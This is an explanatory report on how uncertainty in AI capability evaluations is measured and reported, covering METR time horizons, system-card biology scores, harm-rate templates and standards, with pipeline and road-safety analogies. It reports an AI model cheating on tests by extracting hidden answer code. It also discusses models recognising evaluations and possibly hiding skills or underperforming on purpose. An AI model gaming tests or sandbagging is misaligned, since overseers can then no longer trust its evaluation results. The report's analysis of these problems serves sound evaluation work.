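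In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and none took more than 30 hours. The upper limit of 55 hours therefore comes from extending the curve past the longest task, and it depends on the curve keeping its shape there. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

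### Errors that resampling repeats

The bootstrap cannot reveal a mistake that METR makes in every resample. Until March 2026, for example, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on large values of β, which made the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The logistic shape can also make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make it much shallower, and a shallower curve can reach 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's limitations note (2026) explains that getting better at long tasks can similarly lower a model's 80% horizon.

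*How to game the METR plot* gives an earlier example. METR estimated a 59-minute horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It failed all the tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the curve for shorter tasks too.

The table shows how other choices change the estimate for Opus 4.6, which was the top model when METR tried them.

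| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Only successes on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5.3 hours |

METR says reasonable alternatives generally stay within its confidence intervals. But most of these alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, whereas purely random error would move the estimates in both directions. So an interval could contain every alternative and still be centred too high.

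The correction for human times is the least certain of these changes. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy list tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR added noise to the times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

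Accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect, raising the horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis of the data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

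The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. An error shared by all the models would not affect the doubling time, because if every horizon is 2.3 times too long, each doubling still takes the same number of months.

Some errors affect models differently. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. As a result, METR (2026) shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

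A confidence interval also doesn't show how much improvement a longer horizon represents. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 models with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did. They found that, for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time is almost unrelated to difficulty for AI models. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but they recommend publishing a plot of task difficulty against human time alongside the horizons.

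METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks should reduce the need to extrapolate, but they would not make a time horizon measured on programming tasks a good estimate of skill at work that needs judgement.

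### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. Both alternative estimates are outside the standard interval, so that interval badly understates the uncertainty about how to score the test.

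Each way of handling cheating attempts has a drawback. A model that cheats may also be able to solve the task honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for programming the model never did. For some risks, the cheating itself is relevant, because finding a way into hidden files is a useful skill for an attacker. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond others.

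### Test set-up and under-elicitation

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and controls what information it sees during a test. Changing the harness can change a score more than changing the model. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation used its standard harness to test GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve, and the model scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% the same day with a harness that used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

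The foundation treats the 62.7% as its like-for-like figure, so it is the better number for ranking models. The 99.9% is a better guide to what the model can do with tools built for it. An average of the two would not estimate anything useful. Someone assessing a danger should usually start with the higher score, since an attacker has no reason to use a harness that limits the model.

Testers under-elicit a capability when their prompts, tools or effort fail to bring out the model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes how GPT-4 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities in the original test. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The 100% figure reflects the extra attempts as well as the better software,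 but the rise from 5% to 71% does not depend on extra attempts.

Under-elicitation makes scores too low, so it affects the two ends of an interval differently. A model that succeeds under poor conditions has still shown the capability, but a failure may be due to the conditions. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes how GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated "Zero Energy" network in all 12 attempts. That gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of 78% for its success rate there. AISI described its results as minimum capabilities and said the models could probably do more. It had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test, so even specialists' expectations are a weak substitute for an upper limit.

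### Leaked, faulty and recognisable tests

Test contamination occurs when a model has learned from the test's questions or answers during training, which usually makes its score too high. A developer can look for it by comparing results on public and private tasks. In METR's suite, 34 of the 228 tasks are public, and leaving them out usually changed a model's 50% horizon by 5–10%, sometimes upwards. For Opus 4.6, leaving them out cut the horizon by 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

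That looks like contamination, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks behind the fall. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks, and Opus 4.6 performs especially well on similar tasks elsewhere. Since all five are public, METR would need new private tasks of the same kind to distinguish leaked answers from real skill.

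Faulty questions can push scores in either direction. If an answer key rejects correct answers on a tenth of the tasks, a model with a true success rate of 52% will score about 47% and appear to be below a 50% threshold. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that solved a task and was confident about it could look overconfident because the answer key was wrong. On a verified subset of the tasks, nearly all scores for how well agents predicted their own success improved. According to the comment, such errors can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy.

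Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. They might refuse more requests, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Neither observation measures how much the awareness changed the scores.

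Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, all the results depend on that strategy, which limits how much evidence they can provide together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave safely throughout. A clean result is then at most five times (1/0.2) as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one, whether the evaluator uses a hundred prompts or a million.

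### From test prompts to deployment

A test that finds no harmful answers puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur gives a simple proof. If a model does harm only on prompts that are very rare in the test but make up nearly all of its use, the test can find no harmful answers while almost every answer in use is harmful. To rule this out, an evaluator has to assume something about how the test prompts are related to the prompts in use.

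One possible linking assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test. If the model also behaves the same way in both settings, then

harm rate in deployment ≤ c × harm rate in the test.

A test of 520 prompts with no failures gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. If some kinds of request are up to 10 times as common in deployment as in the test, the upper limit for deployment is 5.7%. If users send a kind of request that the test does not contain at all, the test gives no upper limit for deployment.

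Kaur compared test prompts from AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. She measured similarity in wording and, using a neural network, in meaning. The average similarity among the test prompts was 0.18 for wording and 0.19 for meaning. Between test prompts and real queries, it was only 0.057 and 0.055.

These measurements show that the tests do not represent ordinary use, but they were never designed to. The real queries came from a general collection of chatbot conversations, so the comparison shows little about how closely the tests resemble deliberate attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing tests. Even with such a collection, similar wording would not guarantee similar harm rates, because small changes to a request can sometimes get past a model's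 refusals.

Time horizons have the same gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests. Those data may not be representative either, since employees choose which tasks to give to a model. Still, they suggest that a benchmark can overstate performance at ordinary work while under-elicitation makes it understate what a determined attacker could achieve. A wider interval around the benchmark score would be a poor way to express these two errors, because they have different causes and opposite directions.

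### A failure mechanism outside the index

Engineers face the same problem when a risk index omits a way a structure can fail. Suppose an operator estimates how often two pipelines fail, counting only corrosion and digging accidents. Pipeline P has an estimated rate of 0.002 failures a year (95% interval 0.0015 to 0.0027), and pipeline Q has a rate of 0.004 (0.003 to 0.0053). Q appears clearly riskier.

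But the pressure in P rises and falls every day, and these cycles slowly enlarge cracks in its welds. If this adds 0.005 failures a year, P's true rate is 0.007 and the ranking is wrong. More measurements of corrosion would narrow both intervals and make the wrong order look more certain. PHMSA's national index has a similar gap because it omits operating pressure. Its points for past incidents would reflect some of the extra risk, but only after pipes had failed.

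Past failures can show how much an index might be missing. If an operator investigated 40 independent failures on similar pipelines and found that the index covered the cause of every one, the 95% upper limit on the share of failures with causes the index omits would be about 7%. Applying this limit to future failures assumes that the pipelines will keep operating as they did before. A change from steady to varying pressure could introduce a failure mechanism absent from the old records.

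### Showing the errors that remain

A sensitivity range shows how far a result moves when the analyst changes reasonable choices that the confidence interval treats as fixed. For Opus 4.6, the analyses in the table give a range of 5.3 to 12 hours. This range has no confidence level, because the analyses are not a random sample and a different analyst might have tried others. Reports should therefore give both the range and the confidence interval.

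A confidence interval can include some of the variation caused by test conditions. Princeton's researchers recommend repeating tasks with reworded instructions, reordered data fields and deliberate technical faults. They found that agents often coped well with technical faults but could fail when someone phrased the same request differently. Suppose a score has a standard error of 5 points from the choice of tasks. The evaluator uses one wording drawn at random from many, and the average score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points. This calculation would make no sense for the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, because they are deliberate alternatives and the evaluator can report both scores.

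Where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a success, the evaluator should publish the score under each definition. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 50 hours. If cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's upper limit is 40 hours, so the model would appear to be below the threshold. Under the other two scorings, even its point estimate is above 50 hours. A developer who wants to claim that a model is below a threshold should have to show this under the least favourable reasonable scoring, or explain why that scoring is wrong for the risk in question.

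A positive control applies the same procedure to a reference model known to have the capability, to show whether the procedure can detect it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Suppose a team elicits the dangerous skill from a reference model in 27 of 30 independent campaigns. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but its one-sided 95% lower limit is only 76%. If the procedure never raises a false alarm, one campaign that fails to elicit the skill from a new model reduces the odds that the model has it by a factor of 10 at the estimated rate, but only about 4 at the lower limit.

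A new model might hide its skill, so evaluators can make the control harder by training some reference models to hide theirs and checking how often the procedure still detects that skill.

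## What reports disclose and what standards ask for

AI developers publish test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model, but they often omit some of the numbers that would let a reader estimate most of the sampling error. These are the number of questions, the number of attempts at each question and the number of successful attempts. The evaluator has all of them when the test ends and can report them in one line.

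### GPT-6 Astra's biology scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes four tests of whether the model could help a novice with the laboratory work behind a biological threat. Most of the questions are about how to fix an experiment that has gone wrong. OpenAI gives the number of questions, the model's score and a threshold taken from human experts' results. The text includes neither an interval for any of the four scores nor the number of times the model answered each question.

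Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also gives an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a success. The intervals in the table, which OpenAI did not calculate, use Wilson's method and assume one independent answer per question.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score (95% interval) | Adjusted score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% (50–61%) | 63.11% (58–68%) |
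| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% (33–51%) | 45.37% (36–55%) |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% (51–74%) | 90.00% (80–95%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% (41–56%) | 63.46% (56–71%) |

Averaging repeated answers would narrow these intervals somewhat, and related questions would widen them. TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, but its unadjusted score would stay significantly above the threshold unless the correlation within protocols exceeded about 0.7.

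The decimals in the scores are a clue to the number of runs, though readers shouldn't have to infer it. Each answer in the virology test is either right or wrong, but a score of 55.78% on 322 questions works out to 179.6 correct answers. If OpenAI discarded no answers, it would take at least five runs to produce both virology scores. For ProtocolQA the minimum is three, unless the graders gave partial credit.

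On the tacit-knowledge test, how refusals are scored matters more than sampling error. Astra's score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60. Counting refusals as successes raises it to 54, which lifts it above the threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%.

ProtocolQA is the only one of the four on which Astra's adjusted score is below the threshold. The score's one-sided 95% upper limit is about 53%, so the result barely supports the claim that Astra is below the 54% threshold. The threshold is also an estimate, based on the 80th percentile of 19 scientists' scores. A 95% interval for that percentile would run from the eighth-best scientist's score to the best one's.

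These uncertainties don't change OpenAI's decision, because it already treats Astra as having High capability, meaning it could give novices meaningful help with known threats. The claim that Astra is below the next level, Critical, needs more support. That level covers helping experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI tests for it with four biological prediction tasks.

In one of them, Astra predicted how well 1,100 variants of a viral shell would form, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results. An approximate 95% interval is 0.48 to 0.57, which is below the threshold of 0.600, so this result does support the claim for variants like these. Another task uses data from only three bat coronaviruses, too few to show how much the score would vary with other viruses. OpenAI set the thresholds for the newer tasks partly by surveying 14 experts, and it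 says doing so was difficult.

OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model could do, so the conclusion that Astra is below Critical depends on OpenAI's judgement that better elicitation wouldn't show it reaching that level.

SecureBio's results, which OpenAI includes in the card, also have gaps. On a test of evading biological screening, Astra scored a "new high" of 0.728, against 0.726 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the text gives neither the number of questions nor an interval. On six tasks of reproducing published biological AI models, Astra reached 83% of the published performance and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69%. Results for each task would show how consistent that lead was. A two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.03 if Astra did better on all six tasks, but 0.22 if it did better on only five.

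OpenAI does publish intervals elsewhere in the card. In a test of whether Astra could hide deliberate underperformance, OpenAI collected three answers to each of 400 questions and plotted 95% Wilson intervals. OpenAI doesn't state in the caption whether it treated the three answers to a question as independent, which would make the intervals too narrow.

The card also includes AISI's measurements of how hard a mathematics problem each model can solve without writing out its reasoning. A model that can solve hard problems this way is harder to monitor. Astra's 50% time horizon was 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The chart has a 95% bootstrap interval for Astra only, so readers can't calculate the error in the difference, though a gap of this size is probably real. AISI also says that contamination may have inflated the estimate and that limited testing time restricted its analysis,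 and the interval doesn't account for either problem. In its report on simulated networks, AISI gave exact counts, such as 6 of 10 attempts for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and its outside testers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with a summary of its main conclusions, stated in words. Anthropic treats the model as capable of helping to make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones. It also says its internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. These are claims that a capability is absent or below a threshold, but the summary gives no upper limit for either. The summary also describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly below those of Claude Opus 5 but "within the margin of error", without giving the margin.

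A summary has to leave out most of the detail, but many people read only the summary. Adding a short phrase, such as "estimated acceleration 1.4 times, 95% interval 1.1 to 1.9" (invented figures), would show them how close the result was to the limit.

Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion about acceleration. METR (2026) calls its part of that testing preliminary. It used five tasks and had access to the model for ten business days. If scores on such tasks had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the average of five would extend 25 points on either side. METR says it didn't aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary, let Anthropic review and edit it, and then approved the final version.

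*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that the model succeeded 39 times out of 40 when asked to reduce loading times across a web app. The 95% Wilson interval is 87% to nearly 100%. The result covers only one app, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed on others. Still, readers also need a count and a denominator for results on dangerous capabilities.

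### One harm rate in nine documents

In a preliminary review, Kaur looked for such numbers in nine public documents about frontier models. Only one result gave both the exact numerator and denominator for a binary harm rate. None of the documents gave enough information about how related the answers were.

The one exact result is in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. On 4 of 328 prompts, graders judged a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Claims about deployment should instead use the share of responses that are harmful, because users receive individual responses. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were harmful. If a prompt counted whenever at least one response was worse than the refusal, between 4 and 20 responses were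 harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for every model and every category of harm. The first fields identify the harm, the method of testing and the trial unit, which may be a prompt or a whole campaign. The next fields give the number of trials, the number of harmful results, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between related prompts. The developer also reports an exact upper limit that treats the trials as independent and a second limit that allows for the correlation.

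The template also has fields for the smallest effect the test was meant to detect, which the developer must choose beforehand, and for the test's power to detect it. Other fields cover how often the procedure elicits harm from dangerous and acceptable models, how closely the test prompts resemble those in actual use, and whether the result holds for reworded prompts and new kinds of attack. Finally, the developer states the strongest claim the evidence supports.

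One field in the report states how strong the evidence from a clean result must be. The developer calculates this by multiplying the odds that the model is dangerous by how many times worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If the odds are even and a wrong release is 100 times worse, a clean result must be at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. This takes 915 clean prompts if a dangerous model has a harm rate of 1% and a safe one has half that rate. If the odds of danger are one to four, the required factor falls to 25 and the number of prompts to 639. Printing both inputs lets a regulator who disagrees with them repeat the calculation with other values.

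Kaur says developers already hold all the data the template requires. This is true of the counts but doubtful for some other fields. Kaur acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how often a procedure elicits harm from an acceptable model, and suggests using an upper bound. A developer with 20 categories of harm would also have to complete 440 fields for each model. Developers should report the counts and the trial unit first, because readers can calculate a basic interval from them without the developer's help.

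### What the standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, came out in August 2025 after its developers consulted 23 experts. It asks for a measure of uncertainty with every performance score, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level. For full credit, a report must also give the number of runs and show the uncertainty in text, in a table or in a clearly labelled graph. Human baselines need an uncertainty measure too. OpenAI's text on Astra's four laboratory tests gives the number of questions but not the number of runs, both of which the standard requires.

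The standard lets the evaluator choose the measure of uncertainty, which can cause confusion. Its sample wording gives an invented mean score of 47.3%, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5% from ten runs. Another example gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. That much scatter across ten runs would alone produce an interval of about five points either side of the mean, so the interval in the sample wording appears to cover only the variation between runs. A developer who copied it would report the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, which readers might mistake for the usually larger uncertainty in the underlying skill.

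*STREAM (ChemBio)* is voluntary and assesses only how well developers report a test, so a poor test can get full credit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with the standard and found that all were weak on examples of test material and detailed lists of elicitation conditions. These gaps make it hard to judge errors that uncertainty intervals don't cover.

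The US government's guidance is also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing and running a benchmark, then analysing and reporting the results. It applies only to automated benchmarks, not to uplift trials or expert attack campaigns. NIST AI 800-3, the separate publication on statistical models, has more detail on how to calculate uncertainty.

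The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and assess their risks. The code asks companies to include a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They can't choose a sensible margin without estimating the error in their tests, so they have a reason to calculate intervals even if they don't publish them.

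PHMSA's 2020 guide advises pipeline operators to use uncertainty to decide what to investigate next. It recommends representing uncertain inputs as ranges or probability distributions, then checking how much each one affects the result. If a wide range for one input has a large effect, better data on that input may be worth the cost. The guide also suggests that if a safety measure makes no difference to the calculated risk, the analyst should check that the model includes the factor the measure would change. These are recommendations, although federal rules do require operators to carry out risk assessments.

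AI developers could borrow this approach. On Astra's tacit-knowledge test, the score changes by 27 points depending on how refusals are scored, while sampling error is about 12 points either side of the unadjusted score. Adding questions would therefore help less than testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did for its Critical tests.

### Tests, intervals and error bars

Analysts who agree that a score needs a measure of uncertainty still disagree about which one to publish. A significance test suits a decision with a fixed rule, such as whether to add safeguards, because the developer can set the error rate in advance. A confidence interval shows how large a difference might be, which a p-value alone doesn't, and whether the data rule out a difference that would matter. A Bayesian interval gives the probability that the true value lies in a given range, which is what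 most readers want to know, but the analyst has to choose a prior.

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo argues that the distinction between confidence intervals and Bayesian intervals is largely irrelevant to practical decisions. The two usually give nearly the same numbers when there is a lot of data, but the difference can matter in a small test with no successes. If a model fails all ten attempts, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is 26%. A Bayesian calculation gives 24% if all rates are assumed equally likely beforehand and 17% with another common default, the Jeffreys prior. If a developer required the upper limit to be below 20%, the model would pass only with the Jeffreys prior. Developers should choose the method before the test and publish the counts so that readers can apply a different one.

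There is a similar dispute about error bars on charts. Many AI developers draw bars that extend one standard error either side of the score. Arawjo objects that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, while readers treat it as almost certain to do so. When two bars don't overlap, readers assume that the difference is real. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, bars that just touch correspond to these p-values:

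| Length of each bar either side of the score | p-value when the bars just touch |
|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 0.16 |
| 1.39 standard errors | 0.05 |
| 1.96 standard errors (95% interval) | 0.006 |

Readers who treat a gap between bars as a real difference will therefore find too many differences when the bars show standard errors and too few when they show 95% intervals. Bars of 1.39 standard errors are right for comparing one pair of scores, but too short to show how high or low a single score could be. Arawjo prefers 95% intervals and considers their extra caution reasonable because benchmarks measure skills imperfectly. The wider intervals help prevent false claims that one model is better than another, but they also make it easier to conclude wrongly that two models are equally dangerous.

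Leaving error bars unlabelled is worse than either choice, because readers can't tell whether a bar shows a standard error or an interval about twice as long. Arawjo cites an Anthropic chart whose note describes the bars only as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", without identifying them as standard errors or intervals. If Anthropic resampled only the attempts at each problem, the bars also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

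Arawjo would also like charts to fade outside the 95% interval, reaching near-transparency at 99.9%. In experiments by Correll and Gleicher in 2014, people drew more accurate conclusions from plots that fade than from bar charts with error bars, which encourage readers to treat the end of the error bar as a sharp boundary. Separate bars, even faded ones, can't show how much of the error cancels between models that attempted the same tasks, so a developer comparing such models should plot the difference between their scores with its own interval.

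### A bare result rewritten

Suppose a system card contains the line "Model A 60%, Model B 30%, ten runs each". The developer tested five models on a simulated computer network and drew attention to these two after seeing the results. The counts are the same as in AISI's comparison of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the basic intervals are the same too. A full report could look like this:

| Item | Report |
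|---|---|
| Estimand | The probability that the model takes over this network in one attempt, with the standard harness and up to 100 million tokens |
| Counts | Model A: 6 successes in 10 attempts. Model B: 3 in 10 |
| Unit of analysis | One complete attempt from a fresh start. Steps within an attempt do not count as separate trials |
| 95% intervals (Wilson) | Model A: 31–83%. Model B: 11–60% |
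| Difference | 30 points in A's favour, with a 95% interval from −12 to +60. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37 |
| Number of comparisons | Ten possible pairs among five models. With a Bonferroni correction, the interval for this difference is −25 to +66 |
| Known omissions | Other networks, other harnesses and larger token budgets. No check for leaked solutions |
| Claim supported | Both models can take over this network. The results favour A but do not establish that it succeeds more often |

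Each model succeeded at least three times, so the claim that both can do the task doesn't depend on any of the intervals. It depends only on the successes being genuine, and the developer should check the records of those attempts for cheating and grading errors. The report doesn't support a claim that B's success rate is below a 50% threshold, because the exact one-sided 95% upper limit for that rate is 61%.

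If there is room for only one line, the developer could write: "A succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and B in 3 of 10 on one simulated network (difference 30 points, 95% interval −12 to +60, one of ten possible comparisons)."

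## What omitted uncertainty does to decisions

Suppose that 1,000 road sites all average two crashes a year, and their yearly counts differ only by luck. In any one year, about 17 of them will record six or more crashes, for a total of about 105 crashes. If a road agency puts new signs at those 17 sites, it will count about 33 crashes there the next year, even if the signs do nothing. The sites have returned to their usual two crashes each, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Someone who compares the two years will conclude that the signs cut crashes by about two thirds.

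Local partnerships in Britain put most of their speed cameras where serious collisions had recently happened, so collisions at those sites were likely to fall anyway. In their 2005 evaluation of the national programme for the Department for Transport, Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues found that fatal and serious collisions fell by about 55% at just over 200 urban sites. They attributed about 35 percentage points of this fall to regression to the mean, 9 to a general downward trend and only about 10 to the cameras. The cameras still seem to have worked. For every 100 collisions before, about 56 would have happened without the cameras, so preventing 10 of those was a cut of about 18%. But a simple before-and-after comparison would have made their effect look three times as large.

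AI developers can make the same mistake when they retrain a model to fix its worst results. Suppose a developer tests a model on 40 categories of harmful request, with 50 prompts in each, and the true harm rate is 4% in every category. By chance, about two categories will produce five or more harmful answers, averaging about 5.4 each. If the developer retrains the model on those categories and the retraining has no effect, a test with new prompts will still produce an average of only about two harmful answers per category, an apparent reduction of 63%. To avoid this mistake, the developer can also give the new prompts to the old model. Its count of harmful answers will fall too, and only the difference between the two models' counts on the new prompts can be due to the retraining.

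### Pulling scores towards the average

The empirical Bayes method corrects a noisy score by combining it with the average for similar items. For a site's crash count over one year,

estimate = w × group average + (1 − w) × the site's own count,

w = m / (m + v),

where m is the group average and v is the variance of the true crash rates between sites. The method is "empirical" because the analyst estimates m and v from the data.

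Suppose the crash counts at a group of sites have an average of 2 and a variance of 3. Under the Poisson distribution, chance alone produces a variance equal to the average, so chance accounts for 2 of the 3 and real differences between sites account for the other 1. That makes w two thirds. A site with eight crashes then has an estimate of (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 8), or 4. If the agency puts up signs and the site has three crashes the next year, the estimated effect is a fall from 4 to 3, or 25%, instead of the 63% calculated from the raw counts. Even the 25% is very uncertain, because it depends on a single count of three.

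In the example of the 1,000 identical sites, v is zero, so w is 1 and every site gets an estimate of 2. When v is above zero, more years of data lower w and move the estimate closer to the site's own average. With n years of records, w becomes m / (m + nv), so a site that averaged eight crashes a year over three years would have an estimate of 5.6.

The correction depends on the comparison group. A mountain road with sharp bends may be as dangerous as its record suggests, and averaging it with flat, straight roads would hide this. Analysts therefore usually estimate the group average from roads with similar layouts and traffic levels.

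### Ten inspection slots

One argument against significance tests is that a person who has to choose doesn't need them. An inspector with ten slots should fill them with the ten items with the highest expected risk, even if the tenth is not significantly riskier than the eleventh. Leaving a slot empty would waste an inspection, and choosing at random would do worse on average.

The health economist Karl Claxton similarly argued in "The irrelevance of inference" (1999) that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its lead is statistically significant. Patients lose benefits on average if the service keeps an older treatment because a better-looking one's lead has a p-value above 0.05. Whether to collect more evidence is a separate question, which depends on how much that evidence could improve the decision.

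The argument applies to Models A and B, which completed 60 and 54 of 100 dangerous tasks. The p-value was 0.39, but if all differences between the models were equally likely beforehand, there is about an 80% chance that A is more capable. A team with time to investigate only one of them should choose A. If it tossed a coin, it would choose the more capable model only half the time.

However, the argument is about expected risks, and a raw score can be a poor estimate of them. Suppose 50 short pipelines of 10 miles each and 50 long ones of 500 miles each all have a true rate of one incident per 100 miles over five years. About five of the short lines will have an incident, so their recorded rates will be at least ten per 100 miles. A long line would need 50 incidents to match that, and on average it has five. Short lines will therefore fill roughly the top five places in the ranking, although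 their true rate is the same as that of the long lines.

Empirical Bayes can largely fix this. If true rates vary between pipelines with a standard deviation of 0.5 around the average of 1 incident per 100 miles, the estimated rate is 1.2 for a short line with one incident and 1.6 for a long line with ten. The long line now ranks higher, although its recorded rate is a fifth of the short line's.

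Choosing immediately can also be a mistake if more data are cheap, especially when the decision is hard to reverse. If the team investigates A but B is more capable, it loses the difference between their success rates. The expected loss, counting zero for the cases where A is the right choice, is about 0.76 percentage points. If each point is worth $10,000 to the team, even perfect information about the two models is worth only about $7,600. That might pay for many more runs of an automated test, but probably not for digging up a pipeline.

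The argument also fails when someone publishes the ranking as a finding. Suppose an inspector scores 100 pipelines, and noise accounts for half the variance in the scores. About five of the ten highest-scoring pipelines will truly be among the ten riskiest. The ranking is still useful for choosing inspections, because ten pipelines chosen at random would include only one of the ten riskiest on average. A regulator could accurately publish the list as "ten pipelines selected for inspection", but if the title were "the ten most dangerous pipelines", about half the names would be wrong.

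### Two pipeline ruptures

An inspection slot is also wasted if the inspection method can't find the defect. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes such a case in *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015). In May 2009, a gas pipeline ruptured near Palm City, Florida, after cracks had grown along a weld under loosened coating. The gas did not ignite, and three people had minor injuries.

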